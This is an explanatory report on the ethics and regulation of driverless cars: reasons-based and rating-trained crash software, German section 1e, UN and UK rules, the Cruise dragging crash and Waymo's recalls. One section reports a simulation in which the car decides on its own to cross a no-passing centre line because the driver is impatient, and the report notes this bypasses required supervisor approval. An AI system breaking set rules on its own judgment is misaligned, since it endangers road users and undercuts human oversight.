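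### When may a car break a traffic rule?

Ford's corporate policy is always to follow the law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, the engineer Chris Gerdes describes working with the company on whether this policy should apply to automated driving, and whether a car may ever ethically break a traffic law. Gerdes and the Ford team looked beyond the traffic code to appeal court decisions and jury instructions, and found a duty of care to other road users at the core of these.

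Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles about an everyday case, shown in a video. An automated car, whose passenger has an important meeting, comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty for now, but double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and the car detects no safe passing zone. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about obeying the traffic rule.

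The researchers used the interviews to draw up 13 categories of reasons that a car should consider. They propose letting the car depart from the law, within limits, when strict obedience would undermine important values and the departure is properly justified. The experts interviewed were researchers and industry professionals, so the interviews provide little evidence of what cyclists would accept.

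*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) simulates a similar situation. The software scores the car's behaviour on a scale of 0 to 1 from three points of view. The cyclist wants safety and comfort, the driver wants to arrive quickly, and the policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane. If any score drops below 0.7, the car plans a new path and may temporarily relax the ban on entering the oncoming lane.

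The driver's score stays at 1 for the first ten seconds spent close behind the cyclist and then falls with the time *t*, in seconds. The policymaker's score falls with the distance *d*, in metres, that the car strays over the centre line:

driver's score = e^(−0.2(*t* − 10))

policymaker's score = e^(−0.2*d*)

Without the scores, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With them, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook and arrived after 18 seconds.

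The car therefore broke the rule because the driver had waited too long, not because staying in its lane was dangerous. Overtaking also helped the cyclist, since a car following closely is unpleasant, but it temporarily lowered the cyclist's score by bringing the car close. The formulas also contain a questionable trade-off. Waiting 1.8 seconds beyond the first ten lowers the driver's score to 0.7, and straying 1.8 m into the oncoming lane lowers the policymaker's score to 0.7. The scores match only because the researchers used the same constant, 0.2, for seconds and metres.

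The scores determine when the car reconsiders its path, but not what it does if the reasons conflict. Suryana and colleagues leave that for later work and acknowledge that a threshold doesn't capture how drivers judge whether it is safe to overtake when there is oncoming traffic. On a real road, the car would need a separate safety check that could block overtaking no matter how impatient the driver was.

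### Training on human judgements

Developers can also train the software directly on people's judgements. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that would take over when braking can no longer prevent a collision and choose whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

The researchers wrote 200 crash scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario was a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians on each path. They defined a correct answer for each scenario under two ethical theories. The utilitarian answer was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer was always to stay on course, because swerving into someone would use that person as a means to save others. A program could get every Kantian answer right without using the scenario data, so the researchers used the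 Kantian answers only to check that the training worked.

The researchers trained the utilitarian version with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Two people from a college population, with no training in ethics, compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one. A second model learned to predict their preferences and rewarded the program for choices they were likely to favour. The trained program gave the utilitarian answer in only 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human judgements and rewarded the program directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent.

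Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the two raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm, even when redirecting it would save more people, and that the program faithfully learned this preference. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the training failed. The program swerved right in some scenarios but never swerved left, although swerving left was the correct answer in half of the 200. Someone who dislikes redirecting harm has no obvious reason to prefer right to left. During training, the predicted approval levelled off while the program's performance by the utilitarian standard kept falling, which the researchers themselves describe as overfitting to noise in the ratings.

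The two percentages are also hard to compare. The 42.5 per cent figure is 17 of the 40 test scenarios, but no whole number out of 40 gives 90.3 per cent, so the researchers must have calculated that figure differently. They acknowledge that, with only two raters, they cannot separate personal quirks from wider human preferences. They have not yet connected the program to a simulated car.

Hiring thousands of raters would make the judgements more representative, but an inspector would still struggle to read the resulting priorities from a neural network. Geisslinger and colleagues instead plan to ask people which weights they would choose for the risk-sharing planner. Regulators could then check, before the car goes on the road, how much risk it imposes on a cyclist to save its passenger a minute.

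## What German law requires a driverless car to contain

Germany has made some of these priorities conditions for approving a driverless car. Since 2021 its Road Traffic Act has required an accident avoidance system that puts human life first and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. A manufacturer must meet the conditions before the car may carry anyone on a public road, so they in effect specify part of an ethical layer. They are narrower than the recommendations they are based on and leave several hard choices to the manufacturer.

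### The Ethics Commission's rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people, including philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, to draw up ethical guidelines. The report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) contains 20 rules. It asks designers above all to keep dilemmas from arising, for example by restricting where the car may drive, improving its brakes and making it drive defensively. Several rules deal with harm that the car can't avoid:

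- **Life before property:** the car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- **Personal features:** the car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- **Numbers:** the car must not offset victims against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- **Uninvolved people:** those who take part in creating the risks of travel must not sacrifice those who don't.
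- **True dilemmas:** a choice between one life and another depends on the situation, so nobody can standardise it or program an answer that is beyond ethical question.

The commission knew that the first rule could backfire. A car that damages a road tanker to spare a pedestrian might cause an oil spill, and damage to the power grid could black out a whole region. The commission kept the rule because it was technically feasible and would reduce harm in most cases.

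The last rule is based on a point of criminal law. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may later consider the circumstances and find the driver not culpable. The commission did not think a programmer could turn these case-by-case judgements into a general rule in advance.

### May the car count people?

The commission explains the apparent contradiction in the rule on numbers by distinguishing known victims from unknown ones. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. It held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments. The people on such an airliner would be identifiable, whereas a programmer doesn't know who will be involved in a future crash. A program that minimises casualties could therefore be in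 everyone's interest before any crash happens, much as compulsory vaccination is, even though it harms a few. The commission also requires the program to reduce the risk to every road user equally.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a car must hit either one pedestrian or a group of three. If it tosses a coin, each of the four faces a 50 per cent risk. If it always spares the group, the average risk falls to 25 per cent, but the lone pedestrian's rises to 100 per cent. Over many such crashes, the second policy benefits only people who are the lone pedestrian less than half the time, so someone who usually walks alone would be safer with the coin. The condition looks easier to meet if driverless cars are compared with human drivers, since a much safer car could lower everyone's risk, but it would still lower some people's more than others'.

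The commission also considered cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the car can save only some of them. Saving as many as possible seemed reasonable there, but the members could not agree and asked for more research.

The commission's statements about passengers conflict in a similar way. In one of its examples, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can spare them only by driving over the cliff. The commission says that nobody may oblige a car's user to die for others, but also that people involved in creating the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved. If the children count as uninvolved, a programmer could not follow both statements.

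### What became law

The German government adopted a plan to implement the rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017). The legislation followed in 2021. The bill, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. Under its second paragraph, the car must obey traffic law and have an accident avoidance system that meets three requirements:

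- **(a)** Its design must aim to avoid and reduce damage.
- **(b)** If it can't avoid harming one of several different legally protected interests, such as life or property, it must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority.
- **(c)** If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), a transport ministry ordinance, sets out the details that the approval authority checks. The table compares both texts with the commission's recommendations.

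| Recommendation | Section 1e | Ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Human life before property and animals | Binding | Adds a duty to detect people, animals and objects and weigh the risks to them |
| No distinction by personal features | Binding | Applies section 1e |
| No offsetting of victims | Absent | Absent |
| Fewer injuries overall | Only a general duty to reduce damage | No rule on numbers |
| No sacrifice of uninvolved people | Absent | Weaker version: passengers may not come first |
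| Less harm than human driving | Absent | Tests must be able to show this |

The government said it could not regulate individual dilemmas because any list of them would have gaps, so it preferred general limits on how manufacturers set their software's parameters. The law does not explicitly ban offsetting, but such a ban may still bind manufacturers indirectly, because the government accepts that any rule on dilemmas must respect the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and life. A court could apply the reasoning of the 2006 judgment to a car, though the commission thought that advance programming might be different.

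The ordinance's rule on passengers differs in substance from the commission's. If the car can save its passengers' lives only by endangering other people's, the ordinance forbids it to rank those people below its passengers. But the car may treat both groups equally, so it might still endanger a bystander, which the commission's rule would seem to forbid.

Section 1e also limits when the car may break a traffic rule. If the car can continue only by breaking one, it must enter the minimal risk condition and propose a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, a person who can approve the manoeuvre remotely. The supervisor might let it use the oncoming lane to pass a crashed vehicle. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse and stay safe. In Suryana and colleagues' simulation, the car decided alone to cross the centre line because its driver had waited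 too long, so it would not meet these requirements.

### Turning the clauses into tests

Some of the ordinance's requirements are specific enough for engineers to measure on a test track. When the car has to give way, it must normally keep a calculated time to collision of more than three seconds, which is a gap of about 42 m if the vehicle with priority is approaching at 50 km/h. The car's forecasts must allow for other vehicles braking at up to 10 m/s², enough to stop from 50 km/h in about 10 m.

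Clause (b) is testable in simple cases. The engineer could simulate a crash in which the car must hit either a parked van or a pedestrian, and require it to choose the van every time. The clause becomes unclear when death is only a risk. If the car could either wreck the van for certain or pass the pedestrian with a one-in-a-million risk of killing them, an absolute priority for life would require it to wreck the van. Few people would want that, but the clause sets no level of risk below which property may count. It also doesn't settle how to compare injuries with deaths. Read strictly, it would require the car to break one person's leg for certain to spare another a one-in-10,000 risk of death.

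To test clause (c), the engineer could repeat a simulated crash and change only a pedestrian's age or sex. The car's choice should stay the same. But real children are also shorter than adults and may move less predictably, and the car needs both facts to predict their movement and injuries. The test should therefore hold predicted movement and injury constant, so that it detects differences in the weight the software gives each person. It would not show whether the software is allowed to use age to predict injury.

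The same method works for the rule on passengers. The engineer could swap the risks to the people inside and outside the car and check that the car's decision reverses too.

No test can settle whether a car may consider how many people are at risk, because the law does not specify the right answer. The size of a group is not a personal characteristic, so clause (c) does not forbid counting, and the duty to reduce damage in clause (a) seems to favour it. A manufacturer that feared the constitutional argument could still design its car to ignore numbers, so two approved cars might make opposite choices in the same crash.

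Small risks to many people raise a similar problem. Suppose one path exposes each of 100 people at a bus stop to a one-in-1,000 risk of death, and the other exposes a single cyclist to a one-in-20 risk. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 on the first path and 0.05 on the second, so a car that minimises expected deaths endangers the cyclist, while one that protects whoever is most at risk endangers the crowd. The risk-sharing planner of Geisslinger and colleagues could do either, depending on its weights, and section 1e doesn't prescribe any weights.

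The approval authority has considerable power to investigate such choices. It can have faults introduced into the equipment, must carry out tests in real traffic, and can demand access to the software and its algorithms. But it picks its test scenarios from a catalogue that the manufacturer supplies. The manufacturer must justify the catalogue's coverage, but the ordinance doesn't specifically require the catalogue to include a choice between one person and three.

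### Rules outside Germany

The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles are similar to Germany's. According to Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, they put human life first and rule out discrimination by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. The European Commission also requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks and to run a safety management system.

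The new United Nations rules rely much more on process. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026. They consist of two texts, for countries with different systems of vehicle approval. Both depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

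The UN rules do set a general outcome, which Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* describes as at least the safety of a competent and careful human driver. But the manufacturer helps to define what counts as competent and careful. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer explains how it determined and applied the standard, and no method counts as better than another.

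Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a draft requirement that, when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The requirement doesn't specify whose injuries count or how to compare them. A manufacturer could claim that a car that protects its passengers first complies, though the car would fail the German test.

One of the two texts, a regulation under a 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. A United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026) gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

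The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a careful and competent human driver as its benchmark. It requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim for at least this standard, but contains no rule on whom a car should protect in an unavoidable crash. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN experts that China's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. China's 2025 ethics guidelines for driving automation offer guidance to developers but, unlike section 1e, do not bind manufacturers.

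### Should every car follow the same rule?

The strongest argument for a common rule is that buyers may prefer cars that protect their passengers first, which would put commercial pressure on manufacturers to favour them. For this reason PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, thinks governments may need to standardise the ethical choices built into driving software. A law that binds every manufacturer, such as Germany's ordinance, removes the pressure to favour passengers.

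A rule on numbers would also make manufacturers' liability clearer. The commission regards every killing by an automated car as a wrong, but it would not hold the manufacturer liable if the company had done everything it reasonably could to minimise the risk. It compares this with a death caused by a faulty airbag. Without a rule on numbers, a manufacturer can't be sure that a court will accept its choice as reasonable. Different national rules add further cost. Even within Germany, *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), from the industry association Bitkom, calls for simpler approvals and fewer duplicate checks.

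Much of the case against going further comes from the commission. It argues that if the state prescribed the correct choice between two lives, it would be deciding for its citizens whether they should die, which the commission considers paternalistic and contrary to humanism. But if the law leaves the choice open, the manufacturer's programmers make it instead of the passenger, and they have no democratic mandate. Legislators also make comparable decisions elsewhere, for example when they set the criteria for allocating donor organs.

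A more practical objection is that a mistake in a statute would affect every car at once and might take years to correct. The oil spill example shows that even a sensible rule can go wrong in some cases, and legislators cannot foresee all of them. The government partly planned for this by scheduling a review of the law after the end of 2023.

Germany could meet both concerns by fixing some rules and leaving one open to revision. The bans on weighing personal characteristics and on putting passengers first don't depend on crash data, so they can safely go in a statute or a binding ordinance. The right threshold below which a risk to life no longer outweighs property depends on how well cars can estimate risk, and that will change. Germany could set this threshold by ordinance and revise it as the evidence improves. Manufacturers already have to choose one, at least implicitly, but they don't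 all have to choose the same one.

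## Driverless cars at emergency scenes: behaviour corrected after deployment

German law sets conditions that a driverless car must meet before it carries passengers. In the United States, several dangerous behaviours became known only after driverless taxis were in service, and the operators then had to correct them. In the most serious case, on 2 October 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath.

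A driverless car can misread an emergency, which is a failure of perception. It can also read the situation correctly but follow an unsuitable instruction (a failure of rules) or put a less important aim first (a failure of priorities). An ethical layer can help only with the last two kinds of failure.

### The Cruise crash

At about 9:29 pm, a woman was crossing 5th Street against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 35 km/h and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

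Cruise (2024) later released a reconstruction by the engineering firm Exponent. The table gives the reconstruction's times relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 30 km/h |
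| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 5.8 | The software detects abnormal wheel motion and starts to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 6 m |

Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision according to what they had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car then either stayed where it was or pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic.

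This car pulled over because of two errors. The software worked out where the car had been hit from its tracking of nearby objects just before the impact. The woman was lying in front of the car, mostly hidden from its laser sensors, which could detect only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact, which triggered a response of pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for somewhere else to stop.

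Both errors were failures of perception, but the rule was also flawed. The software treated anything the car hit, other than a vehicle, as a possible pedestrian, yet the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that a car should not move until it has established where every pedestrian is, including anyone underneath it. He also points out that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, need not be the state with the lowest risk.

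Koopman thinks the car should have waited briefly for Cruise's remote staff. They connected to it within five seconds, but by then it was already dragging her. He suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to clear the road quickly because people had criticised its stranded cars for blocking traffic. If so, Cruise's priorities were also at fault.

A car that waits after a collision can block an ambulance or cause another collision, but these risks are small if help arrives quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody is under the car after one collision in 1,000. If every car waited 30 seconds, the 1,000 waits would block a lane for a little over eight hours in total and could save one person from this kind of injury.

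### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

Exponent concluded that the car might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car could have avoided her by braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact. The Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that. The conclusion is more convincing for human drivers, who typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

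Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up earlier, from about 9 to 22 km/h, while the woman was crossing its lane. The software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other care as necessary, and Koopman thinks the car may have broken it. The software relied on its prediction instead of this rule. She did leave the lane in time, as predicted, but the extra speed left the car less time to react when the Nissan threw her back.

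### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled 950 copies of its driving software on 2 November 2023, a month after the 2 October crash. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that it had updated the part of the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. With the update, the car would have stayed still after the crash. Cruise had already installed the update on test cars with human supervisors and promised to install it on driverless cars before they returned to service.

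The filing does not specify whether the update made the software better at locating a person or less likely to move the car when a person's location was uncertain. The difference matters because better detection might still fail for someone lying in another position. A rule to stay still under uncertainty would also protect people whom the sensors had missed in unforeseen ways. The recall did not cover the acceleration towards the crosswalk.

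The correction also depended on what Cruise told regulators. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials on 3 October. According to Koopman, Cruise still left it out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators, and blamed causes including poor leadership and failed video calls. Smith (2024) points out that both Cruise and GM were the firm's clients.

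### Fire engines, ambulances and police

San Francisco's emergency services were complaining about driverless cars before a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023. In July, Streetsblog California (2023) reported a police union leader's complaint that the cars did not respond when officers demanded that they stop blocking the way. The collision injured the Cruise car's passenger, and the DMV asked Cruise to reduce its operations.

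Three years later, in an open letter to developers dated 8 July, the national regulator described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a design that works as intended but is not good enough for the situations it encounters. It rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", and planned to meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

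The letter did not name any company or incident. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) links it to local reports that a car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, partly blocked fire engines heading to a burning apartment building in Dallas in late May. Videos reportedly showed other Waymo cars blocking an ambulance and driving through an active police scene. Waymo did not immediately respond to a request for comment. NHTSA threatened to use its enforcement powers, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) says it was unclear how the agency would penalise a company for something that can send a human driver to jail.

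Some failures at emergency scenes come from poor perception, such as not recognising a flare, and others from the wrong rule, such as stopping in front of a fire engine that the car has recognised. Stopping is the usual fallback when a car's software cannot interpret a situation, so designers who programmed cars to stay put after the Cruise crash could make the second problem worse. To reduce the conflict between staying put and making way, they could program a stopped car to move aside for an emergency vehicle, unless the car had just been in a collision and nobody had confirmed that the space under and around it was clear.

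Under California rules from 2026, emergency officials can keep driverless cars away from an incident, even if the cars don't recognise it, by sending the company an electronic boundary around the area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* states that cars inside must leave, no others may enter, and a company can lose its permit for violations. The company has two minutes to direct its cars out of the area or away from it, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. At 40 km/h, a car covers about 1.3 km in that time. The boundary can therefore keep cars away from a long-lasting fire, but a car that is already close when the first engine arrives still has to recognise the scene on its own.

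### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's cars had a similar problem with roadworks. In Phoenix, they drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo restricted its freeway driving in the city. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day.

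Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars entered the zones because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because they did not recognise the zones, or both. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told reporters that the car behaved erratically as the lanes merged, which fits the first explanation.

Better cameras would not solve the problem if its main cause was the software's priorities. A lane closure protects people working on foot, and software that gives more weight to its distance from merging traffic than to the closure may cross the cones whenever a merge gets tight. Reversing the two priorities could also be dangerous, because a car might then hit a lorry to avoid crossing into an empty lane. Designers could use a rulebook like that of Censi and colleagues to rank avoiding a collision first, staying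 out of closed lanes second and keeping a comfortable distance third. The car would then cross the cones only to prevent a crash. It would also need a rule for what to do after crossing them, since the recall covered cars that kept driving at speed inside the zone.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, according to a summary of the recall, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The update was meant to help the car avoid construction zones and detect when it was in one. The problem returned after Waymo resumed freeway rides. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November.

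The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. An officer had to swerve in front of it to make it slow down. It is unclear whether the software failed to recognise what the patrol cars were doing, which would be a failure of perception, or recognised it and tried to pass anyway, which would be a failure of rules or priorities.

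On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said that earlier corrections had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody was hurt on Route 101. Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

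Waymo issued two more recalls that month, both covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, reports Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and says Waymo had no final fix, so the cars were staying off freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an update for the hand signals was already in place.

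### What software could correct, and how fast

The May 2026 recall in the table is the clearest example of a failed rule. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane they could not safely cross, but slow down instead of stopping.

| Problem | Likely failure | Correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise car moves after hitting a pedestrian | Perception and rule, perhaps priorities | Update to collision detection and response | One month from the crash to the recall |
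| Waymo cars do not stop for flooded lanes | Rule | Tighter weather limits and new maps by 20 April 2026 | Final fix still in development when Waymo filed the recall on 6 May |
| Waymo cars enter construction zones in spring 2026 | Perception, priorities or both | Software update from 16 June | 66 days from the first entry, but cars entered a closure again in November |
| Waymo cars enter closed lanes in November 2026 | Not established | Cars stay off freeways | No final fix by late November |
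| Waymo cars do not stay stopped for police signals | Perception or rule | Software update | Reportedly in place around the time of the recall |

In most of these cases, the companies first reduced the danger by limiting where their cars drove. Waymo took its cars off all freeways one day after the May incident. The software update began four weeks later and did not solve the problem. Limiting where a car may drive works even if nobody yet knows whether perception or priorities caused the failure, but it works less well for emergency scenes, which can appear on any street.

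Even the flooded lane, where the car already detects the hazard and only its response is wrong, has no simple fix. A rule to stop for every possible flood would strand cars at puddles, and stopping suddenly on a fast road could cause a rear-end crash. Waymo still had to decide how likely a flood must be before the car stops, which may be one reason it chose weather limits first.

### What 270 million miles can show

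Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents might suggest. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Potter adds that Waymo claims a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes. The comparison is Waymo's own and depends on how well it matched the human drivers to its cars' routes, but a difference this large is strong evidence that the cars are safer in ordinary driving.

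The figure does not measure most of the harm that NHTSA was worried about. It counts only crashes, so it leaves out a patient's death caused by a car delaying an ambulance, or a car driving at speed past road workers without hitting them. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries behind its November recall, so those entries would not have raised its crash rate.

Average safety can also improve while risk shifts from some people to others. Waymo's cars may make passengers and other drivers much safer, but make road workers and people waiting for a fire engine less safe than before.

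Rare crashes are difficult to measure even over long distances. Cruise estimated that its software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, but its cars had driven only about five million miles before October 2023. At the higher of those rates, a fleet has a 61 per cent chance of driving five million miles without such a collision. Over 270 million miles, the estimated range of rates implies about 3 to 27 collisions. After the crash, Cruise's chief executive nevertheless defended keeping the fleet on the road, calling the collision extremely rare and pointing to the company's overall safety record.

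A simple formula shows how much a clean record can prove. If an event has a probability *p* on each occasion and has not happened in *n* independent occasions, the highest *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level comes from:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A kind of crash that never happened in 270 million miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles. This estimate also assumes that the software and the roads stay the same, but Waymo updates its software and has expanded from city streets onto freeways.

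Regulators could get a more useful measure by counting encounters instead of miles. If a car meets 300 construction closures and enters none, the formula gives a maximum plausible failure rate of about 1 per cent. Lowering that maximum to 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 closures without a mistake. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so it could collect this record before its driverless cars return. The DMV could then define "reliably" as a maximum failure rate for each type of scene, with a stricter limit where people are working on foot.

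## Building the layer in or adding it later

Trentesaux and Karnouskos argue that designers should build the ethical layer in from the start, but their fire simulations didn't compare this with adding it later. Cruise and Waymo changed how their cars behaved by sending them new software, which may suggest that a manufacturer could add a whole ethical layer to a finished machine in the same way. Better evidence comes from safety engineering, studies of the cost of late software changes, and a system that the US Air Force added to fighters already in service.

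### Hardware limits the choices

An ethical layer can choose only among actions that the machine can carry out. A software update could program a driverless train to start an evacuation when it is stuck in a tunnel, but it couldn't add the smoke sensors or emergency power that the evacuation depends on.

Adding such parts late is expensive because someone has to reach each machine, find space and power for the part, and check that it doesn't disturb anything already there. Adding an exit to a building or tunnel, for example, may mean cutting through a wall. The cost can stop a retrofit. The US Coast Guard dropped its plan to put lockout valves on ships' existing carbon dioxide systems after operators objected to the expense. Manual overrides raise the same problem because they need their own hardware. A disconnect switch that works only through software could fail along with the layer it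 is supposed to stop.

This is a good argument for choosing the hardware early, but not for settling the rules early, since designers could fit the sensors and a spare computer and write the rules later. However, the sensors they need depend on the rules. A system that protects whoever is most at risk must detect where each person is, while one that always drives the train out of the tunnel needs only the train's position. Designers therefore need at least a draft of the rules before they order the parts.

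### Tracing a principle to a design decision

Regulatory approval is another reason to start early. Regulators often want to see a safety case, which for a machine with an ethical layer has to cover the layer's choices. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander propose that developers do this by stating an ethical principle and translating it into a risk profile that specifies the risks to reduce first. The developers then derive design requirements from the profile and collect evidence that the vehicle meets them.

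The risk profile is necessary because total risk doesn't determine the design. UK law requires developers to make a system's overall risk as low as reasonably practicable, but several designs can meet that standard while endangering different people. For example, if engineers make a car's object detector more sensitive, it misses fewer objects, but the car brakes more often for objects that aren't there, and erratic braking can itself cause a collision. The table shows how three aims lead to different designs.

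| Developers' aim | Risk profile | Design decision | Drawback accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents of any kind | Reduce the most likely risks first | A steady driving style | The car occasionally misses an object |
| Fewer fatal accidents | Reduce the most severe risks first | More sensitive detection | More false alarms and less efficient driving |
| Fewer poor people in accidents | Protect a chosen group and reduce the highest risks first | Priority for detecting pedestrians | More false alarms and erratic driving |

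An engineer who adjusted the detector only to give passengers a smoother ride would also be choosing between these aims, probably without recording the choice. Menon and Alexander therefore want developers to describe each risk by who might be harmed, where and when the harm would occur, and what would cause it. The people harmed could be passengers, other drivers, pedestrians, or residents who breathe the exhaust. Developers would also have to tell the public about any trade-off between these groups.

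The finished safety case has to show that the developers followed a professional code, that the vehicle's ethics fit local law and social norms, and that the design follows from the chosen profile and works as required. It also has to show that the developers will look for and correct behaviour that emerges later and conflicts with the principles.

Checking local law at this stage can prevent expensive mistakes. In one of Menon and Alexander's examples, developers worry about the reputational damage of being the first company whose car injures a child, so they program the car to prioritize avoiding children over adults when it must hit someone. That design would break Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. The developers would find this out while writing the safety case, when the design is still easy to change.

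Menon and Alexander allow selfish motives such as this one into the safety case so that outsiders can see them. Their method doesn't establish which risk profile is right, and they had not yet tried it on a working case study. Publishing a trade-off is also much weaker than obtaining consent, because pedestrians who object still face the risk when they cross the road.

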